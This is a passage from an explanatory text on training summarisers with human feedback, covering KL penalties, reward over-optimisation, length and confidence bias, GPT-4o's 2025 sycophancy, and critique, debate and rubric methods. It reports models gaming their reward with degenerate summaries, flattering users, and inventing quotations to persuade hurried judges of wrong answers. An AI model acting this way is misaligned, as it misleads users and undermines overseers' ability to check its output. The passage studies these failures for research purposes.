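P(new) is the probability that the policy assigns to the summary, and P(old) is the probability that the original imitation model assigns to it. The weight β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which MAUVE also uses, so researchers call the term the KL penalty.

With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, a summary that scores 2.0 but is 40 log units from the starting model gets a reward of 2.0 − 0.05 × 40 = 0. A summary of average reference quality, which scores 0, would get the same reward if the policy was no more likely to write it than the starting model was. At 40 log units, the policy is e^40, or about 200 quadrillion, times as likely to write the summary as the starting model was. If the summary is 40 tokens long, each token is on average only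 about 2.7 times as probable. The smaller model's final policy was on average 18 units from its starting model and the larger model's was 14, which lowered their average rewards by 0.9 and 0.7 points.

The penalty encourages the policy to keep trying varied summaries and holds it close to the kind of text that the reward model has learned to score sensibly. It does not measure quality, because it penalises an excellent departure from the starting model as much as a terrible one of the same size.

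### How good the summaries were

Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. That policy had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. OpenAI reports 70% for the policy with 6.7 billion parameters, but part of that preference came from its summaries being longer than the posters'. Adjusting for length lowers the figure to about 65%.

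Labellers also scored summaries out of seven for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Training on comparisons improved all four, especially coverage. The larger policy's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' own summaries and 20% for those from an imitation model of the same size.

The improvement carried over to CNN/DailyMail articles, although the comparisons and the reinforcement learning had used only Reddit posts. The larger policy's news summaries averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, against 4.41 for the equivalent Reddit imitation model. A model of the same size trained on the news references scored 5.40, but its summaries averaged 300 characters, compared with 175 for the policy's. OpenAI says the policy's summaries rated higher than the human-written references when length is taken into account.

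Beating those references is a modest achievement, because many of the news ones were poor. OpenAI acknowledged that neither set represented the best that people can do, and that its models had probably not reached human level. The judges also came from the workforce that OpenAI had trained to share its standard, which gave a policy trained on that workforce's choices an advantage over models trained without them.

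The experiment also doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of money than good examples. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons and couldn't afford to spend as much on high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The later experiment that trained GPT-4o on authors' complete works suggests that better examples can improve a model's writing a lot.

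The method soon spread to general assistants. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested what the reward models responded to by giving them pairs of summaries in which one ought to be better. The table shows how often each model scored that summary higher.

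| Better text | Worse text | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| Summary after a labeller's small improvement | The same before the improvement | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | The title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Summary of an embarrassing story | The same with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

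The first two results are impressive. Swapping people's roles would barely affect ROUGE-1. A separate group of people preferred the summaries with small improvements 84.1% of the time, and the larger model did almost as well. When one labeller corrected a summary that said the writer no longer liked a girl, the score rose by 0.64. But the score fell by the same amount when another correction said that an encounter involving a picture of a tarantula had led to a lost phone rather than a lost friend.

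Nobody had programmed the reward model to check people's roles, but it began as a language model and may already have been able to recognise an implausible version of a story. If so, the comparisons only had to teach it that such errors lower a summary's quality.

The last two rows show how uneven the models' judgments were. The larger model was much worse than the smaller one at rejecting a title repeated twice. The smaller model usually preferred a summary of an embarrassing story when it ended with an unnecessary request for advice, presumably because many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, and good summaries of those posts often include the request.

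### How much of the standard was in writing

The labellers weren't choosing purely by instinct, so these results don't show that the reward model had captured a sense of quality that nobody could state. The researchers had compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and written instructions for the labellers. The instructions asked whether a summary captured the essence of the post, was clear and accurate, served the same purpose as the post, was concise and kept the post's style. Qualities earlier in the list generally mattered more.

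A separate guide for scoring summaries out of seven was more specific. It capped the accuracy score at 5 if a summary made even a small claim that the post didn't support. It also explained that an accurate summary doesn't mix people up. The reward model's best result in the table was therefore on something the researchers had already described in writing, although the model never received the guide.

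The researchers told labellers in their instructions that there "aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. Like Polanyi's medical students, the labellers needed practice as well as written instructions. New labellers worked through a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these comparisons the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked quickly enough and agreed with them often enough, and continued to discuss difficult cases with them in a chat room and on video calls.

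The written criteria couldn't settle one comparison between two summaries of a text by a woman planning her wedding. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she worried that she would cry while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble organising her bridesmaids. The first summary covered the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying dresses on. The second was entirely accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. All seven could have followed the instructions carefully, because the first summary better captured the essence of the text while the second was more accurate.

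#### What agreement can establish

On a set of summaries from the smaller imitation model, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). These margins of error are too wide to conclude that the labellers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another, but the labellers' training had evidently worked.

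Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

and p is about 0.84. Even a perfect reward model would then match a single researcher only 84% of the time. The larger reward model matched individual labellers 71% of the time on these summaries, about as often as the labellers matched one another. Low agreement with individuals is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is bad, although the calculation fails if some pairs, such as the wedding summaries, have no right answer.

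When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of them may have given way to a persuasive colleague. But the increase suggests that people could often explain why one summary was better once they saw the pair, even though they couldn't write a rule in advance that would settle every pair. Much of the quality that comparisons capture may be practical to describe only case by case.

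The comparisons mostly added weights to the written standard, such as how many missing details are worse than one small inaccuracy. The researchers supplied the criteria and much of the taste behind the weights. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) prints a prompt for an AI judge of summaries that uses nearly the same definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage as the 2020 guide. The prompt shows that much of the standard fits on a page, but not that the AI judge weighs the criteria as the labellers did.

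The weights also depend on who the labellers are, just as they depend on who the writers are in the Pyramid method. OpenAI acknowledged that its method can optimise for a well-defined behaviour but can't determine what that behaviour should be. It thought that deciding what makes a good summary was "fairly straightforward", which is more plausible for a short Reddit post than for a council's budget.

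### When a higher score meant a worse summary

A reward model that is right about most ordinary summaries can still be badly wrong about unusual ones, and training a policy against it tends to produce the summaries it gets wrong. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several policies against an earlier version of the smaller reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written references.

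Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the starting model, labellers' preference for their summaries peaked and then fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people judged to be worse.

One policy ended up about 250 log units from the starting model. At the usual penalty weight of 0.05, that distance would have meant a penalty of 12.5 points, so the policy could get that far only under a much weaker penalty. It summarised a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics with a text beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The rest was a complaint about his long-term fitness and a demand, with swearing, that somebody change the policy. Its summaries of posts about a broken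 fridge and a flatmate who kept the rent followed almost the same formula.

These texts still conveyed roughly what the posts were about, and many ended with a plea for help. That fits the smaller reward model's tendency to favour requests for advice, although the researchers didn't trace the pleas to it. No labeller would have asked for this style, but the reward model was trained on comparisons of much more ordinary summaries, which gave it little information about how bad the style was.

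#### Why quality can rise before it falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains the problem with three possible outputs for one prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the untrained model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a feature unrelated to quality. Suppose this feature is 1 for the worst output and 0 for the other two. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output gets the highest reward. The reward still looks sound on the two common outputs because it ranks them correctly.

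The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's old probability by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. That gives these figures:

| Penalty weight β | Good output | Mediocre output | Bad output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
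| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones, because the bad output is too rare to matter much. Once few mediocre outputs are left, most of the further gain in reward comes from replacing good outputs with bad ones. The reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

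### Measuring over-optimisation

Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model made 100,000 comparisons between answers to a wide range of written instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

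They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. If a program writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in the gold score is approximately

gain = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, a sets how fast the answers improve initially, and b sets how much over-optimisation reduces that improvement. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the selected answers would be no better than the starting model's. The researchers fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

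Training could reach higher gold scores with a larger reward model or more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A larger policy started out better than a smaller one and gained less from training, but it did not over-optimise noticeably more.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep the policy from reaching absurd summaries, but it doesn't make the reward model better at detecting them.

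Random error that follows a bell curve can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, with a variance of 3 for quality and 1 for noise. Each extra point of score then brings an average of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75, points of real quality. Average quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. For it to fall, the errors must have a different distribution, such as the long tails that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied, or be systematic, such as undeserved credit for a plea for advice.

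### What later work has found

Newer methods adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described it well. Correcting for length didn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that with these methods the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the comparisons. The problem persists without a reward model because the policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons.

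Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues recommended after the endless Pong rallies. Labellers would then see the strange new style and reject it, and the next reward model would learn to give it a low score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of this process. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

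Collecting far more comparisons at the outset also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the most that training can gain:

gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. OpenAI's dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The natural logarithm of that number is 11.1, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 13.4. If the number of comparisons is what limits the gain, then by this rule ten times the labelling would give about 10% more improvement. A developer should increase K only in step with log M, because going further risks over-optimisation.

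In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory behind it makes the simplifying assumptions that quality scores follow a bell curve and responses are independent, so the 10% figure is a rough guide to what another summariser would gain.

An imperfect reward doesn't always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether optimisation favours the outputs that the reward model overrates. A developer can't tell this from the reward model's average accuracy on ordinary summaries.

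Much of the later evidence relies on models as judges. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth, and the 2024 study of direct methods used GPT-4's choices. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still trains on the Reddit summarisation task, but uses GPT-4 for the final judging, which people did in 2020. Such experiments can measure how far a policy departs from its judge's preferences, but they can't reveal mistakes in those preferences because they treat the judge's choice as correct.

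## What human judges reward by mistake and what they cannot see

A model trained on people's choices picks up their mistakes as well as their taste. In 2019, a year before its better-known Reddit summariser, OpenAI trained a summariser that learned mainly to copy from the source text. The labellers liked its summaries much more than the researchers did.

### A summariser that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. For each judgement, a labeller picked the best of four summaries. The researchers collected 60,000 judgements for each kind of text and kept retraining the reward model as the policy improved.

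The policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It showed some skill in choosing them, since its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "hey". Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked its summaries slightly less than those of a program that copied the first three sentences.

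Copying tends to keep a summary accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model that copied, and found that the source supported everything in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones. Another model, which learned to imitate human summaries before training on labellers' choices, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. But only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

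The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. It is quick to check that a copied sentence appears in the source, while checking a paraphrase requires understanding both texts. Labellers who looked mainly for copying could therefore work faster, and their choices trained the reward model to favour copying. The researchers were slow to notice because new judgements went into training almost immediately. By the time they identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

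When Ziegler and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A researcher and a labeller agreed less often, though the paper gives the figure as 38% in one place and 46% in another. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing the model with the same workforce that trained it was "perilous", because success would show only that the model had learned what those people rewarded.

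The labellers' judging was mainly at fault, but the researchers had set the instructions and the pace of work. Stiennon and colleagues changed both in 2020. They worked closely with their labellers and collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them before training. Their labellers gave poor marks to summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts, whereas labellers in 2019 had preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time.

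Closer work with labellers probably explains much of that change in judgement, though the 2020 team had also filtered out many of the Reddit posts. It doesn't fully explain the policy's more original wording, because the 2020 policy started from a model trained by imitation, and the 2019 results show that this alone greatly reduces copying. On news articles, even the carefully trained labellers preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which were often poor.

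### Credit for length

The 2020 reward model nearly matched people at recognising a labeller's small improvements to a summary, except when the improvement made the summary shorter. In those cases, Stiennon and colleagues report, the larger reward model preferred the shorter, improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

A longer summary is often better because it covers more, so a reward model can predict many choices correctly by rewarding length itself. A policy trained against that model can then raise its score by adding words that tell the reader little. The larger policy did write longer summaries than the imitation model of the same size, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explained about a third of its advantage.

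Later experiments with general assistants found a stronger effect of length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model only for length and still reproduced most of the measured improvement from preference training. This suggests that both the reward models and the tests of improvement gave too much credit for length.

One remedy is to change the question that labellers answer. When Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise novels, they asked labellers how good each summary was for its length. Another is to correct the results afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares assistants' answers. In simplified form, their *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fits

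log-odds that A beats B = difference in quality + γ × difference in length

and then sets the length term to zero to estimate who would win at equal length. If that term is 0.4, the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time before the correction and 50% after it. The correction raised the test's rank correlation with a large public vote on the same assistants from 0.94 to 0.98.

Correcting for length can also remove credit that a longer text deserves. Adding "and has not said how it will replace the savings" makes the library summary longer, but also better for the finance officer. A formula based only on word count can't separate that improvement from the added length.

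Length bias comes partly from the data, in which longer summaries tend to be better, and partly from the method, which lets a policy make summaries longer without making them better. The human judges contributed less to the bias, since they were better than the reward model at recognising when cutting a summary had improved it.

### Confident wording

People also trust a text more when it sounds confident. "The council delayed the closure after a fire" sounds more authoritative than "The council seems to have delayed the closure, perhaps because of a petition", although only the second is a fair reading of the passage.

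*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examined what an overall rating measures. One group of crowd workers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source had a much smaller effect.

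The marks for particular errors also depended on the workers' overall impression of a text. Sometimes the researchers showed a text with the wrong request, so that a summary of one article appeared as a summary of another. Workers rightly called these texts irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though the instructions asked whether the statements were true in themselves, which swapping the request couldn't change. Evidently the workers decided that a text was bad and then found more faults in it.

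To test the effect of confident wording, Hosking and colleagues had models write some answers "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others cautiously. Crowd workers then checked the answers for errors without seeing these instructions. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The workers missed factual errors and misrepresentations that the researchers found, and they missed more in the assertive answers. The workers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

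Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that confidence raised the ratings. The hidden instructions are stronger evidence because the researchers used them to change the tone, but they also changed some of the content. The researchers' own checks weren't a perfectly neutral standard.

The judges were at fault in this experiment, and training on such judgements could make the problem worse by rewarding a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in other ways. The comparison also shows that a model can get good ratings without sounding as assertive, which suggests that developers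 could train for both quality and a modest tone.

### Agreement with the user

An assistant can also please people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. A 2023 study that Hosking and colleagues cite found that training a model on human preferences can make it sycophantic at the expense of truth.

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

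OpenAI's usual tests gave good results, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said this was the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up is a useful record of whether someone liked an answer, but it doesn't show whether the advice was sound, which the user may not find out for months. People who rate answers to their own questions also have a stake in the result that a paid labeller lacks. The data was therefore predictably biased, but the more serious fault was that OpenAI gave these ratings too much influence and relied on tests that couldn't detect the effect.

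### When readers disagree

Judges sometimes disagree without either being mistaken. The resident and the finance officer want different summaries, and each is right about what they need. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a labeller may be clear about which summary is accurate and which covers the important topics, but still have to choose between summaries that each fail in some way. Averaging more choices gives a more precise result, but doesn't settle how much each failure should count.

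Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose labellers split 60–40 between the resident's summary and the finance officer's, as in the earlier example with a Bradley–Terry gap of ln 1.5. If the starting model writes each summary half the time, the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of weight β writes them in the ratio

resident's : finance officer's = e^(ln 1.5 ÷ β) : 1 = 1.5^(1/β) : 1

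With β at 1, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, which matches the labellers' 60–40 split. With β at 0.05, the value in OpenAI's 2020 experiment, it is 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. The policy then almost never produces the finance officer's summary, although two in five labellers preferred it. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because going from an even split to near-certainty moves the policy only about 0.7 log units from its starting model, compared with the 14 to 18 units that the 2020 policies moved.

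Real policies needn't reach this optimum, but preference training does seem to make outputs more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained by imitation with models also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on tasks that included the Reddit summarisation task. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were much less varied.

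Models from different companies can also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. Preference training may contribute to the similarity, but the models also learn from much of the same text, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

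In the same study, 25 people judged each of a set of answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even if the answers were similar in overall quality. Here too, a single score doesn't show whether people were lukewarm or divided.

This fault comes from the method and can occur even when every labeller judges carefully. Training separate reward models for residents and finance officers would avoid it, but developers would first have to identify the groups, and they would need to know which kind of reader was asking.

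### Judging a book without reading it

The labellers in these experiments could usually read the source if they took the time. A novel makes that impractical. Wu and colleagues estimated that a dataset of whole-book summaries would cost more than 50 times as much per example if somebody had to read each book. They divided the work instead:

1. A program cuts the book into sections, and a model summarises each one, with earlier summaries for context.
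2. The program joins groups of these summaries together, and the model summarises each group.
3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

Each summarising step usually makes the text five to ten times shorter. At a factor of eight, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 12,500 words, then to about 1,600, then to about 200. At every level, labellers compared two summaries of a text short enough to read, which above the lowest level was a set of earlier summaries. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on the labellers' own summaries and then on their comparisons.

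For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones on average.

Many of the models' book summaries read like lists of events. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the highest-rated summary from a model trained only by imitation moved from his view of politics to "He introduces Laura", a woman with breast cancer, and then to American policy in the Middle East. The best summary from a model also trained on comparisons was more coherent, but it still mostly listed the main events of his presidency.

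#### How small errors build up

In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only a short section and wrote that he had proposed marriage. When the model then combines its section summaries into a higher-level summary, a labeller would compare the result only with those section summaries. A summary that repeated the mistake would look correct, and one that left out the proposal might seem to have missed a major event.

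If each of three levels preserved a given point correctly 90% of the time, the final summary would get it right only 73% of the time (0.9³). Wu and colleagues did find that whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level. Training on the higher levels didn't solve the problem, since models trained only on the first part of each book did about as well as those trained on the whole tree of summaries.

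Some important things never reach the final summary. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. The labellers could judge every step well and still approve a summary that missed the point of the book. The problem comes from dividing the task, which works only if someone can tell what matters in a section without knowing the rest of the book.

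Dividing the task also makes the final summary easier to check. A reader can trace a surprising claim back through the lower summaries to the passage it came from. That would expose the mistaken proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, but only if someone suspected it. It wouldn't help a reader notice a clue that the model had left out at the first step.

The experiment also helped answer a question from 2020 about whether labellers' time is better spent on comparisons or on writing good examples. For summaries of single sections, 5,000 written examples plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written examples. With twice as much data in each case, the mixed approach was clearly better. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. They therefore seem a better use of time once a model has learned the basics from examples.

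### Approval without correctness

When judges can't check an answer properly, a model may learn to persuade them rather than to be more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using long passages from QuALITY. Their model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. They trained it with either a reward model based on people's ratings of such arguments or a general one based on users' choices between chatbots' answers.

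The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. A typical passage was roughly 3,700 words long, so reading it in full would have required more than 1,200 words a minute. The readers earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Before training | After training |
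|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, reward model for these arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Wrong decisions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers approved, reward model for these arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Wrong answers approved, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but readers approved its answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the specialised reward model and 9.4 with the general one. With the specialised reward model, readers made more wrong decisions than they would have by tossing a coin.

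Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. When it defended a wrong answer about free access to research journals, it made up quotations that gave figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies. One reader agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

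#### A dispute about the cause

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that the original experiment gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. During training, the code cut most stories so short that GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the trained model picked the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

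They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the choice of model or the form of the prompts.

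The original team replied that they had left the information out on purpose, because human judges often can't check a long source either. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the 2024 paper didn't mention it. Chandna's team tested only one of the three original set-ups and didn't repeat the human study.

The human results are still good evidence that hurried readers approve more wrong answers when the arguments are smoother. They are weaker evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, because this model had few ways to earn more reward besides sounding convincing. The judges' lack of time and the training design both contributed to the results. Developers can avoid the design flaw by giving models the source, but they can't always give judges time to read it.

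### Helping the judges

Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best of several. Two people may disagree about which of two faults is worse but agree that both are real. A model can help by pointing out possible faults for a person to check.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of short summaries that answered a question about a passage. Labellers who saw these critiques found about 50% more faults than labellers working alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. Wen and colleagues say most later work on helping judges has omitted this demanding test.

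The labeller might read in a critique of Candidate B that the passage doesn't mention a fire. She can check that in a moment, even if she would have missed the error herself. But the critique doesn't help her with faults the model leaves out, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could detect some faults they failed to describe.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more errors than paid human reviewers, but it also reported errors that weren't there. People working with the model caught about as many real errors as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

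In a debate, the judge hears criticism of both answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to questions about QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't read. A tool marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

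More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, which seems to contradict the result from Wen's team. But the judges had an opposing debater to point out weak arguments and a tool to expose false quotations, while the readers in Wen's experiment were given only one side and had to find its invented quotations themselves.

Each of these questions had one right answer, with evidence in the text. Two debaters could show a labeller that Candidate B's fire is invented, because the one defending it would have no genuine quotation. If they debated whether a summary should mention the missing savings, both could quote the passage accurately, and the labeller would still have to decide whether to judge for the resident or the finance officer.

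## Writing the criteria down

Developers can write down the standard for a good text so that a labeller knows whose needs to consider. In training, they use a rubric and reward the policy for meeting its criteria. This tests fairly directly whether people can state what makes a text good. If they can, a judge who follows the rubric should make the same choices as people, and a policy trained on it should write texts that people like.

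### How a rubric becomes a reward

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight.
2. The policy writes a response.
3. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion.
4. A program turns these decisions into a single number.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for the last step:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … )

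Each w is a criterion's weight, and each s is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then raises the resulting score, as it raised the reward model's score in OpenAI's summariser.

Suppose the rubric for the library passage has three criteria:

- Accuracy: the passage supports every claim.
- June: the summary says that the library will stay open until June.
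- Savings: the summary says that the council hasn't explained how it will replace the savings.

Candidate A meets the first two and Candidate B only the second. The summary "The council gave up a saving without saying how it would replace it" meets the first and third. Their rewards depend on the weights:

| Weights for accuracy, June and savings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Savings summary |
|---|---|---|---|
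| Resident (5, 4, 1) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Finance officer (5, 1, 4) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The resident and the finance officer can agree on the criteria, and on which summary meets which, and still rank the two true summaries in opposite orders because they weight the criteria differently. Choosing the weights means deciding what the summary is for. Even equal weights are a decision that June and the savings matter equally.

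A weighted sum also lets a summary offset a false statement with strengths elsewhere. If Candidate B added that the council has not explained the savings, it would fail only on accuracy, and with equal weights it would tie with Candidate A at 0.67. To guarantee that a false summary never beats a true one, a developer has to give accuracy more weight than all the other criteria combined, or make it a condition that a summary must meet before the other criteria count.

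Even the accuracy criterion needs some interpretation, since a strict judge could fail Candidate A for the word "won".

### Learning the rubric from people's choices

Writing a good rubric by hand for every prompt is expensive, and Sadler's objection to preset criteria suggests that any such list will leave something out. Language models can write rubrics cheaply, but they tend to produce generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that two good responses both meet. Several systems from 2026 therefore use people's comparisons to find better criteria.

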